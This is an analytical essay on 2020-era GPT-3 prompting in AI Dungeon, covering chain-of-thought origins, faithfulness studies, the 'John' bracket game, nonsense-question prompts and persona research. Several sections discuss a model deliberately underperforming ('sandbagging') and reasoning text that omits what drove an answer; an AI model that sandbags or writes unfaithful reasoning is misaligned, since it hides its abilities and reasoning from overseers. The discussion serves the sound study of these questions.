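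The claim that the trick came from AI Dungeon was also discussed on LessWrong, in an argument about whether publishing such discoveries speeds up AI. One side held that the trick had stayed within a small circle around the game for a few years, and that laboratories took it up once it was public. A commenter on the other side doubted that the game was the source, arguing that anyone who wants a model to do mathematics would try having it write out the steps. The commenter said that people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to benefit. The reply was that several sources, including Gwern, traced the trick to AI Dungeon.

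Both sides can be right, since being first and being influential are different things. The players have a strong claim to have been early. Their posts date from July 2020, a year and a half before Wei and colleagues' paper, and they used a general model that nobody had trained to show its working. But Ling and colleagues had already trained models to write out their steps for algebra problems in 2017, and Wei and colleagues name that work as the pioneering example. Robertson called his own idea "un-original" in July 2020.

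The evidence for influence is weaker. By 2021 an academic paper on prompt programming had cited Robertson's post and kleptid's tweets, so researchers could have found them, but that doesn't show that anyone at Google or OpenAI got the idea there. The commenter's account of what people discussed inside the laboratories is just as hard to check from outside. Independent discovery seems more likely, because the idea is a natural one and there was already published work to build on, but a few dated documents from the laboratories could change that.

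### Do the steps show how the model got its answer?

Holo's explanation helped produce her answer, but it may not describe everything that went into the answer. The model might work out part of the result within its layers and write steps that merely look right. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time. An ordinary model from the same company did so 7% of the time. Training in reasoning seems to help a good deal, but R1 still left out the hint's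 influence in about two out of five of these cases.

Stechly and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *Beyond Semantics*, in small models they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from correct records of a search, and others from records that belonged to different mazes. The second group did about as well, and in some tests better, so their intermediate text evidently helped without being a true account of the problem. This is harder to reconcile with the scrap-paper explanation, and with Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots did not help. Training may explain why the dots and the mismatched records had different effects, since Wei and colleagues only prompted a finished model, while the maze models could learn to use text that means nothing to a reader.

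Models also need written steps less than they did. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a problem frontier models can solve without any chain of thought, and Gwern's directory gives the result as three-minute problems, with a 50% chance of success. A product like 17 × 24 is well within that range. If such a model writes out the steps of an easy calculation, they may only help the reader.

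On harder problems, long chains of reasoning go along with better answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus recalls that researchers at Apple had dismissed such reasoning as an "illusion of thinking" that collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Reasoning models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem. Pavlus still considers the science "far from settled", and the medals don't settle it, because a correct proof doesn't show whether the model found it through the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

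Newer models may also do some of the work without writing it out. In September 2026 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In general, a model with recurrent depth can run through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it use more computation on a hard token than on an easy one, which GPT-3 could not do, and carry intermediate results forward without writing them down.

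## Did the character set how clever the answers were?

When Holo got a sum wrong, GPT-3 may have been unable to do it, or it may have written a mistake because one suited the scene. In the summer of 2020, people began arguing about how to tell the difference because of another AI Dungeon character, a slow pupil called John. The question had practical importance for players because, if a dull character could make GPT-3's answers worse, a brilliant one might make them better.

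### A pupil called John

Arthur Breitman, a programmer, used AI Dungeon to stage a lesson on balanced parentheses. A string is balanced if each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one, with none left over, so "( )" is balanced and ") (" isn't. A string can be checked by counting from zero, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing one. It is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. In Breitman's game, a teacher shows a student named John one string after another and corrects him, but John keeps getting them wrong.

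Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this might be the first case of "an AI pretending to be stupider than it is". He wrote that GPT-3 might be unable to recognise balanced brackets, or might manage with a different prompt. But it might also have recognised the pattern during this game and written John's errors anyway, because its job was to predict what John would say. He asked his readers whether, given John's answers so far, they would expect him to succeed in the next lines.

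Yudkowsky found it alarming that nobody could say which of these had happened. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it had any means of telling whether GPT-3 had "sandbagged", or underperformed on purpose, in that game. Outsiders could try new prompts, but the question was about a run that was already over. Answering it would require the exact input, the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random draws), and a way to read what happened inside the model as it chose John's words. Only OpenAI could have kept those records, and only OpenAI had the model's parameters. Yudkowsky would not pay for a demonstration that GPT-3 failed at such strings however people prompted it. He expected the bounty to go unclaimed, and one reader put the chance that anybody could find the answer in the parameters at about 1%.

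Several readers on LessWrong thought the question was odd. They expected a program that predicts text to write a dull character dully, and one of them called this "so blatantly the thing you'd expect to happen". Breitman didn't think GPT-3 had pretended either. He wrote that the plain model would probably define a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal) if the prompt began a definition, but in a role-playing scene it would predict that your stoner friend or young nephew doesn't know. Another reader compared John to a cartoon. If you ask for a cartoon and get one, you haven't learned whether the program could have made a photorealistic picture. The reader thought dialogue was different only because users easily forget what they asked for.

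The word "pretending" also caused confusion. In its worrying sense, a model that pretends to be stupid would pick a less likely continuation to serve some further goal, such as hiding an ability from its makers. If John's errors were the most likely next lines, no such goal is needed to explain them. In 2023 Yudkowsky compared a language model to an actress who plays someone she knows well and reproduces that person's mistakes, which doesn't make her equally prone to error.

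There was also some evidence that John's mistakes had little to do with his character. One reader counted 18 correct answers out of 32, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Breitman had mentioned that the model sometimes gave wrong verdicts in the teacher's lines too, which he had edited out, and playing a teacher gave it no reason to make those mistakes. GPT-3 also didn't keep John's ability consistent. It wrote that he had answered everything correctly by the end of the lesson and had learned all of elementary mathematics within days, but later it had him miss a string whose answer the teacher had already given him. The simplest explanation came from a reader who thought that GPT-3 had guessed at the first few strings and got most of them wrong, and that the easiest pattern to continue was then for the teacher to tell John he was wrong.

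A score near half is weak evidence either way, because a model perfectly imitating a confused pupil would score the same as one that was guessing. Answers that were almost always wrong would be better evidence. The chance of missing 32 yes-or-no questions in a row by luck is about one in four billion, so a model that did this would have to be using the right answers to choose the wrong ones. One reader proposed looking for a prompt that made GPT-3 do this.

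Another reader described a test that needed no sampling, because GPT-3 can assign a probability to text it didn't write. One could put the same question in two prompts, one with a clever speaker and one with a dull speaker, and compare how probable the model makes the correct answer in each. Repeating this with harder and harder questions would show where the gap between the two speakers closes. This would have been a far better test than anything in the transcripts. It could show that the character changes the answer, but not whether the model had worked out the right answer before writing the dull speaker's wrong one.

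### Nineteen, then twenty

Some readers thought that last question was worth pursuing. One of them used an exchange from the Holo games as an example. The player asks Holo to add 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1. "19?" she says hopefully. She looks at the screen, her face drops as she reads the correct answer, and she says "20.... I lost again..."

The correct answer is 20, and GPT-3 wrote it two sentences after writing 19. It may have computed 20, then subtracted a little because Holo was supposed to lose. But 19 may also have been an ordinary mistake, since GPT-3 was often wrong by a small amount, as when it told another user that half of 102 was 50.5. It may then have reached 20 by guessing a number close to 19, because the narrator had treated 19 as wrong and the nearest alternatives were 18 and 20. Or it may have computed 20 only on the second attempt, because the sentences in between gave it more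 passes through its layers. The exchange fits all of these explanations equally well, and the reader who quoted it used it to ask what tools would be needed to tell them apart.

Researchers later built tools of that kind. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models a set of examples with either correct or wrong labels, followed by a new case to label. They then read off a provisional answer from each layer of the model, not just the last. In the early layers, the answers were about equally good with both kinds of example. Beyond a certain layer they diverged, and accuracy with the wrong examples fell from there to the end. A few late components that copied the false labels caused part of the drop, and disabling them made it smaller. This looks a lot like the models reaching a better answer first and making an error afterwards. However, the models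 were smaller than GPT-3, and copying bad labels is simpler than predicting what a slow pupil would say.

To write mistakes because John would make them, GPT-3 would also need to keep track of what a character doesn't know. A reader suggested testing this with two games, one with Jean, who speaks French, and one with John, who doesn't. The player would address John in French and see whether the model continued in French. Alex Turner had already tried something similar with the Hawking character from his interviews. He told Hawking that Bob is pretending to read a book in French, a language Bob doesn't know, when his friend Steve asks for a summary. He then asked Hawking what Bob does.

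Hawking first explained what he would say about the Revolution. When Turner asked what *Bob* would say, Hawking replied, "Bob says he didn't understand it." In other attempts, Bob told Steve to go away or protested that the complicated words were "not real French". One Bob refused because his brother Charlie had threatened, during a childhood game of hide-and-seek, to kill him if he ever found him with a book. Turner thought that 20 to 30% of the replies were decent and that the others were wrong or irrelevant. That is too many good replies for nonsense text that happened to fit, since there are endless ways to answer such a question badly, but too few to support the idea that GPT-3 was carefully managing John's ignorance through a whole lesson. Another participant objected to this way of asking, and predicted that GPT-3 would reliably keep a character ignorant in some situations and reliably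 fail to in others.

### Looking for someone who could balance brackets

One reader spent a good deal of time in AI Dungeon looking for a cleverer character than John, who might do better if John's dullness was the obstacle. Offering characters $1,000 to take lessons didn't help, and neither did describing them as mathematicians. The characters rarely answered in symbols. Typically the narrator just reported that Bob had written the answer on the blackboard and that it was correct.

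The reader then reasoned that a machine would have no motive to play dumb, and switched to the game's cyberpunk setting to use a calculator that printed BALANCED or UNBALANCED. It printed BALANCED for (A+B)^2 and UNBALANCED for (A−B)^2, though the brackets in both are balanced. Asked to evaluate (25%) (75), it gave 50, "which rounds up to 51". The reader threw the calculator away and got a hundred new ones, which were no better. A simulated Python session handled some simple loops but couldn't tell which programs had unbalanced brackets.

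The reader concluded that the model was closer to an autocomplete than to an actor. The failed calculator is some evidence against the idea that John's character was the only obstacle, but it is weaker than it seems, because a calculator in a story is also a kind of character, and stories contain plenty of broken machines. These games also seem to have run on the free version, since the reader mentions switching to the premium one only later, for a game about a mathematician writing out balanced examples. In that game, GPT-3 produced more and more opening brackets. The reader had the mathematician interrupt himself with "this is ridiculous", and the model copied the interruptions for a while, but eventually it wrote only opening brackets.

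People with access to OpenAI's API had mixed results. One reported their first attempts on four short strings, without selection. GPT-3 classified all four correctly, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen. Another found that the model could repair the brackets in f(f(f(x))) but not in a bare string like ((())). That person suspected a general weakness at counting without writing the count down, which step-by-step answers had reduced in arithmetic. So GPT-3 could do some of what John couldn't, on strings shorter than many of his, with a better prompt that left John out. Whether it did any of this while writing John is unknown.

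### Nonsense questions

A similar dispute arose over GPT-3's knowledge. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, a programmer with API access, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person can tell its conversation from a human's. Lacker began with OpenAI's suggested prompt for answering questions, which contained five factual questions and their answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that the sun and a blade of grass have one eye each. It said that one sporgles a morgle "by using a sporgle", and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered, "I understand these questions."

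Lacker took this to mean that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense. But he admired its wrong answers about presidents, which all named people who had ruled something connected with America at about the right time, and he warned that other prompts could change the results drastically. Every question in his prompt had a straight answer, so a made-up number of eyes was a natural continuation, while a refusal to answer would have broken the pattern.

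Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that everything depended on how the prompt introduced the conversation. "It's not trying to be right", he wrote of GPT-3, which was only continuing the text as the AI in it would. He rewrote the prompt to describe a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then rejected questions it had answered for Lacker. Cammarata had not tried many prompts and said he might have been lucky.

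In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti, a blogger who also had access to GPT-3, tested the limits of the trick. He added more examples and set the temperature to zero, so re-rolling would not give him a different answer.

| Kind of question | One of Sabeti's examples | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | How is paper made? | 10 of 10 |
| Rarer or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
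| Physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Impossible to know | What's Larry Page's Gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

This is a good result for a model that had just answered a question about how many eyes the sun has. But "sorted correctly" only means that GPT-3 treated a sensible question as sensible. It also said that one can walk to Mars and that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. The perfect score on common facts also came after Sabeti changed his prompt. GPT-3 had dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both questions beginning with "How" in his prompt were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, and GPT-3 stopped making the mistake.

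That mistake suggested that GPT-3 was partly matching words, and Sabeti tested this by rewriting his nonsense examples as sensible questions. GPT-3 wrongly answered "yo be real" to six of these eight questions, which aren't in the table. One of the six was "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which it apparently rejected because a nonsense example had mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

Sabeti also looked at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. For "How many bonks are in a quoit?", the model gave "yo" 36% and "A" 17.5%. When he typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 continued with "A quoit has two bonks." The new prompt had changed which reply was most likely, but at an ordinary temperature the brilliant AI would still have given a silly answer fairly often.

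Cammarata's prompt made the character a brilliant AI, gave it permission to refuse, supplied the words for refusing and showed it doing so, all at once, so it is unclear whether the brilliance helped. A later version suggests that it wasn't needed. In 2022 a LessWrong user called rictic, replying to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, told GPT-3 to answer real questions and say "yo be real" to nonsense, without mentioning a brilliant AI. GPT-3 rejected a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa and gave a sensible cause of death for Richard I. It also rejected a meaningful question about the size of the house in which Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century political writer, grew up.

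Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Gary Marcus in 2020 through an acquaintance, suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) changed the prompt so that GPT-3 could also say "I don't know", gave it three examples and published every question he tried. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, a reasonable question since there are nine muses and eight planets. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne had ever smoked tobacco or whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. But it rejected a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, and it got five of the seven questions it actually answered right. Davis judged this better than chance but unreliable, which seems fair. Lacker's transcript had wrongly made GPT-3 look unable to reject nonsense at all. The better prompts showed that it had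 a rough ability to do so, even when it wasn't playing a clever character.

### The "smart" instance

Turner had been more hopeful. He advised anyone testing GPT-3 to get a "smart" instance, meaning a conversation in which the model was writing someone intelligent. He found that including writing by smart people in the prompt tended to improve the answers to other questions, and he had to warm up the Hawking character with unrelated physics questions before the interview with the bullets.

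Turner's most striking example came from a less successful conversation. A character called GPT-3 told him that a bullet fired upwards "hits something and explodes". The model then wrote Turner's next line, in which "Turner" objected that bullets don't explode when they hit things. One of his readers saw the same thing happen with a question about plates. The Hawking character got it wrong, and the model went on to write a correction in the reader's name. The reader inferred that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on". These cases are better evidence than the Holo exchange, because the model corrected the error without a narrator announcing that there was one. They still don't show that the model had the right answer when it wrote the wrong one, because an explicit mistake can be easier to correct than to avoid, for people too.

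Other readers compared prompts for the same question. One could not get GPT-3 to say how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. Another put the question under the heading "Exercise 11", followed by "Answer:", and GPT-3 replied eight. The first reader then tried this prompt in AI Dungeon and needed twenty attempts to get the same answer, with most of the replies giving four. Giving the character a famous name did not guarantee a good answer either. When asked about falling objects, one Albert Einstein pointed to his head and said, "This is why I wear my hair like this!", as Einstein might in a comedy.

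In all these cases people kept what worked. Sabeti came closer to an experiment in another post from July 2020, using fiction instead of questions. He gave GPT-3 the same invented title and author each time, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. He ranked the four lines in advance by the quality he expected. He put a line describing the story as "award winning" first, followed by the same line without that phrase, a line in the voice of an amateur that ended in "plz enjoy", and a line crediting the story to fanfiction.net, a site where fans post their own stories.

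Sabeti then published the first five stories for each line. He left out only four of his 24 results, which weren't stories (one was a copyright notice). Under "award winning", a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". Under "plz enjoy", one narrator promises not to lie about what happened "to my family and I" in 1999. Under the fan-fiction heading, children find black things wriggling in the dirt, and their parents call scientists, who say they are cockroaches. He thought the quality followed his ranking, and he found more spelling and grammar errors in the fan fiction.

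The difference is easy to see in several of the stories, and because there was little selection, this is some of the best evidence from that summer. But there were only five stories per line, judged by one man who knew which was which. One of the fan-fiction stories opens with a hunter with a can of beans who hears something like bare feet in mud behind him, and that opening would fit in the award-winning group. More importantly, a good imitation of an amateur story is amateurish. Sabeti's prompts changed what kind of writing GPT-3 should produce. Turner claimed that such a change also affects whether the answers are true, and testing that requires many questions with known answers.

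### Counting the right answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on computer code. The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 programming problems. Then they gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones or none, and ran its program to see whether it worked. Codex wrote worse code after buggy code than after correct code, even when instructed to write correct code regardless of bugs in the previous code. The gap grew with the size of the model.

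Codex showed the same effect as the John example, with clearer evidence. It wrote better programs when given good prompts, so inability can't explain the worse ones. Nobody in the prompt had a name or a personality, but the earlier solutions implied a careless programmer, and Codex continued as one. Bad prompts hurt larger models more, presumably because larger models are better at picking up what sort of author they are continuing.

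Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried several introductions. GPT-3 did best with one that told it to take questions literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. It was then truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. It did much worse with an introduction whose sample answers were false. Turner would have predicted the direction of this difference, but part of the gain came from answering less often, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful than smaller ones, since they were better at reproducing what people commonly say.

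Neither test included the simplest form of Turner's advice, telling the model it is an expert. This became common practice once chatbots arrived, but the results have been disappointing. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) gave models from four families 2,410 factual questions and 162 roles, from family members to specialists in various fields. On average, the roles did not improve accuracy over having no role. A 2023 version of the paper used fewer models and reported consistent gains from some roles, but the larger test did not reproduce them. Picking the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy a good deal, but methods for choosing the role in advance did little better than chance. One would expect this from luck, since with 162 tries at a multiple-choice question, some role will usually hit the right answer,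 just as a player who re-rolls often enough will usually get a good reply.

Tests of models in 2025 found much the same. *Playing Pretend* (Basil and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was a physics expert before a physics question made no significant difference, except with one of the six. Playing an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered a model's scores. Playing a layperson, young child or toddler did too, and harmed accuracy more often than playing an expert helped it. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine models and 27 tasks, reported slightly better results for expert characters, which usually either helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the character could lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage points.

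There is strong evidence that a prompt can make a model answer worse than it is able to, but weak evidence that a clever character makes it answer better. A prompt can easily keep a model from using an ability, but describing Stephen Hawking can't give it one it lacks. The effect of a character also depends on how the model answers by default. Today's chatbots answer as a competent assistant before anyone tells them to be an expert, so the instruction adds little. GPT-3 in 2020 had no such default. A bare question might have come from a quiz, a joke or a forum full of people guessing, and a prompt that ruled out the worst of these could improve the answers without making the model any cleverer. Turner's advice may therefore have been good for the model he was using. His interviews don't show how good it was, because he never put the same questions to Hawking and to an ordinary character and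 compared the number of correct answers.

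## How much of this was AI Dungeon and not GPT-3?

Turner's advice to find a "smart" instance led another LessWrong user, Rafael Harth, to test how sensibly GPT-3 could talk about ethics. In *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, Harth (2020) collected replies ten at a time, without picking the good ones, and printed forty of them, which was rare that summer. The replies puzzled him, and a remark from the game's creator explained why.

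### Two buttons

Harth invented Amalia Torres, a philanthropist and utilitarian (someone who judges an action by how much good it does overall) who gives brief, precise answers. In a custom game on Dragon, an interviewer asks her two easy questions, whether to murder someone for no reason and whether to save a drowning child. The interviewer then asks whether to press button A, which kills ten random people, or button B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

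Harth reached this question in two ways. First he entered the interviewer's lines one at a time and let the model write Amalia's answers. Then he started a new game and pasted in the whole conversation, including those answers, as a single prompt. The text was the same, so a program that predicts the next token from the text so far should have produced the same range of replies.

He ran this comparison twice. In the first round he re-rolled Amalia's answers to the easy questions until they were good. In the second he kept the first answers he got, apart from one restart, and they were worse. Amalia said saving the child wasn't a good idea, since there were "so many other things more important than drowning children out here".

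| Round | How Harth entered the conversation | Chose B | Chose A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy answers re-rolled) | Line by line | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | Pasted | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 (first answers kept) | Line by line | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Pasted | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The table counts only replies that name one button as the choice. Harth gave no count for the last set, so that row comes from the replies he printed. He thought five of the ten replies in the first pasted set were sensible. The only one that chose B was "Button A...I mean button B", and two others told him to press both. Three more were "The one that saves more lives", which means button B but doesn't name it. If those three count as choosing B, the gap in the first round shrinks to seven against four, which could easily be luck with so few replies.

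The second pasted set is clearly worse. In one reply Amalia suggests killing all the children so nobody has to worry about saving them later, and in another she hopes to get through the interview more quickly. All ten replies in this set begin with "(Sigh)" or "Oh", while the ten Harth got line by line open in eight different ways, which is a strange difference for one model continuing one text.

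Harth had assumed that it made no difference who had written the earlier words, and he looked for flaws in that assumption. The discarded replies might have affected later ones, but the gap was still there in the second round, when he hardly discarded anything. The game might have fixed some random setting at the start of each session, so he restarted, pasted the conversation again and generated ten more replies, which looked much like the previous ten. He concluded that the model was "path dependent", meaning that its reply depended on how the player had reached a point in the conversation as well as on the text. If so, nobody could properly replicate someone else's game beyond the model's first reply.

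One reader suggested that Latitude wrapped each input in extra text before sending it to the model, and that pasting everything at once therefore gave the model different text. Harth replied that he had always assumed the effect came from Dragon and not GPT-3.

### The first reply

On 2 August Walton revealed that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. Harth had therefore compared two different models' answers to the question about the buttons. When he entered the conversation line by line, GPT-2 wrote only Amalia's answer about murder, and GPT-3 answered the button question. When he pasted everything in, the button question was the first one the game had to answer, so it went to GPT-2.

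The explanation works only if re-rolls of the first reply also came from GPT-2, since Harth collected his ten pasted replies by re-rolling. Walton didn't mention re-rolls, but if they had come from GPT-3, anyone could have bypassed the safeguard by pressing one button. So GPT-3 wrote every reply in a custom game except the first, which Harth thought was the only part others could replicate.

Another player, oceaninthemiddleofanisland, had nearly worked this out. In *How far away is this from being implementable?*, they noticed that choosing "custom" seemed to give a weaker model and that editing one of the ready-made openings avoided the problem. They thought the weaker model was Griffin, the one free players used, and that it wrote the whole game. It was hard to tell from the replies which model was writing. They had once used Griffin for a day without realising, because its Indonesian was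 still quite good.

A customer who had subscribed specifically to get GPT-3 asked Walton where Latitude had disclosed any of this. Walton replied that GPT-2 handled an extremely small number of requests and that basically the whole game ran on GPT-3. That was true for someone playing an adventure, but a person who pasted in a question, read the answer and started again would have seen only GPT-2's output. This probably happened to the reader who tried to reproduce Robertson's dialogue and got the disappointing answer about recursive_sum().

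Turner's interviews also used custom mode, but this compromises them less because he had already been talking with the Hawking character when he asked about bullets. By then, Dragon would have been writing the answers.

Harth's two line-by-line sets still allow a fair comparison, because Dragon answered the button question in both. Amalia chose the deadly button in none of ten replies after two decent answers, but in three of ten after she had been callous about the drowning child. This would be expected if GPT-3 kept to the character that the earlier answers implied. But with so few replies, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

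### What else Latitude had changed

Even after the first reply, players were using a modified version of the GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues had described. According to Walton, Latitude had halved the context, fine-tuned the model on text adventures and disabled certain tokens.

The fine-tuning probably affected the characters most. Adventure stories are full of danger, sudden reversals and secretive strangers, so a model with extra training on those stories is more likely to add them to an interview about physics. The fine-tuning also introduced specific characters. According to TV Tropes, names such as "Count Grey" and "Kyros" appeared so often in unrelated adventures that they became a running joke, which Latitude acknowledged. In the summer of 2020, one player complained that within about two pages a space pirate had become a rebel soldier, then "Emperor Kyros a brutal tyrant", then a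 member of the Church.

In May 2021 someone using the name Aurora examined the original fine-tuning stories and traced the intruding characters to them. Much of the writing was poor, and some of it contained extreme violence and sexual abuse. A character who appeared in Dragon without the player asking for one might therefore have been there because such characters were common in those stories, rather than because GPT-3 had inferred who would fit the scene. Captain Gruz, a grinning officer with hidden orders, fits Sotala's space opera well, but he would also fit many amateur adventures.

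The adventure stories may also explain why Turner found warming up so important. If Dragon tended to write like them, a page of sensible physics would have made it less likely to do so. Turner may therefore have gotten a "smart" GPT-3 partly by counteracting Latitude's fine-tuning.

The shorter context mattered most in long games. An opening description like Amalia's would drop out after a few pages unless the player had pinned it. After that, the model had only the character's recent lines to go on, and one odd reply could change her for good. Players saw something like this at the end of July 2020, when Latitude cut the game's memory limit by mistake. One complained on Reddit about a man who introduced himself as Jack, a soldier, then said he would help but wasn't a soldier. Another time, the player went to visit the king and suddenly became the king. But OpenAI had changed the underlying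 model in the same few days, so the shorter memory may not have been the main cause.

Disabling a token sets its probability to zero and raises the probabilities of the others. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the game blocks the first, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The game also had a safe mode, on by default, that made sexually explicit tokens less likely, according to *How To Make GPT3 Work Reliably*, notes from a talk about building AI Dungeon. A foul-mouthed pirate might therefore have been politer in the game than in GPT-3's unaltered output. The talk also covered frequency and presence penalties, which make a token less likely once it has appeared. If Dragon used them, they would have made characters less likely to repeat a catchphrase and made tasks like John's brackets, which repeat the same two symbols, harder.

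In 2021 Latitude added an automated system to detect sexual content involving minors. Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* quotes the company admitting that it had not told players about the test in advance. Players were upset mostly because Latitude's staff could read what the filter flagged. The filter came too late to affect the interviews of summer 2020, but it is another reason not to treat a game from 2021 as equivalent to them.

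Players also had less control over sampling than API users, who could set the temperature to zero, look at the probabilities of individual tokens, or ask for several completions and keep the most probable one. Paying players had at least a "randomness" slider. One kept it at 1.0 and found that lower settings made Dragon repeat itself.

Dragon also changed from month to month. After the change at the end of July, a player ran five ready-made adventures, and in four of them the character died within three actions. In the fifth, the hero finished the quest in one action and retired as a blacksmith two lines later. The same player found that characters had become "whiners" who asked about ten questions before agreeing to help anyone, though nobody had rewritten the openings to cause this. Walton blamed OpenAI's change and said that Latitude was working on reverting it, and several players soon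 reported that the game was back to normal. Quality dropped again in March 2021, in the most dramatic decline players reported.

OpenAI's own service also changed over time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 again about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. Earlier answers had included a theory that the tweets brought business to North Korea. In March 2022, GPT-3 answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation.

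### Failures found through the game

Marcus and Davis used AI Dungeon to look for problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve. They tried problems in the game, dropped those it answered reasonably, and kept no record of them. Summers-Stay then ran the rest on GPT-3 itself, most of them twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the 157 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, so GPT-3 succeeded in almost half of the runs on problems that the game had failed.

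An identical model could have produced the same result, so it doesn't measure how much worse Dragon was. Suppose the game solved each problem half the time, at random. Marcus and Davis would have kept the problems it failed, and the same model would have solved about half of those on a second attempt. To measure the difference, someone would have had to rerun the problems in the game as well. Marcus and Davis call the numbers "essentially meaningless", because they chose hard problems and included some near-duplicates.

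The failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* all came from GPT-3, not from AI Dungeon, but the game influenced the wording of the prompts. Many address the reader as "you" because AI Dungeon worked better that way. In the best-known one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it but can't smell anything because you have a cold, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

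Marcus and Davis took this to mean that GPT-3 didn't know grape juice was harmless. They had tried the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and at temperature zero the drinker ended up in hospital each time, which they graded as a success. Grape juice was the only harmless addition and the only one that killed the drinker. This supports their view that GPT-3 was not reasoning about what was in the glass. However, the story also reads like a turn in a text adventure, where a sniff that reveals nothing is a clear sign that the drink is dangerous, and death is a reasonable prediction.

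When Marcus and Davis introduced the story as one of several questions about which mixtures are dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture". They didn't think this made GPT-3 reliable, because a user can't know in advance which wording will get the right answer. Sabeti instead took the effect of wording to mean that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. The two sides were arguing about different questions. One successful prompt can be enough to show that GPT-3 has some ability, but someone who wants advice about a drink needs it to answer correctly however they ask.

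### How many tries?

Marcus and Davis selected for failures, while players usually selected for successes. If 30% of replies are good, five tries will produce at least one good reply 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). That 30% is about the top of Turner's estimate for his question about Bob and the French book.

| Share of replies that are good | At least one good reply in 1 try | In 5 tries | In 10 tries |
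|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Re-rolling makes a bigger difference over a whole conversation. If 30% of replies are good, ten good replies in a row would occur about six times in a million without re-rolling. A player who allows up to five tries for each reply would get ten in a row 16% of the time, and one who allows up to ten tries would get them 75% of the time. Each good reply takes a little over three tries on average, which may not feel like much selection to the player.

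The same arithmetic applies to critics. If 90% of a model's replies are good, a critic who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

These figures assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Re-rolling doesn't help if that chance is close to zero, as it may have been with Turner's sum about birthday cakes. The figures also leave out changes to the prompt, which lsusr found more useful than discarding replies.

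AI Dungeon may also have filtered GPT-3's replies before players saw them. Latitude's *How are AI responses generated?* (2023) explains that the game ranks several replies, shows the player the best one and often keeps the others for retries. If it already did this in 2020, a reply that a player reported as the first attempt might have been the best of several. If 30% of a model's replies were good, a game that always picked the best of three would show a good first reply 66% of the time.

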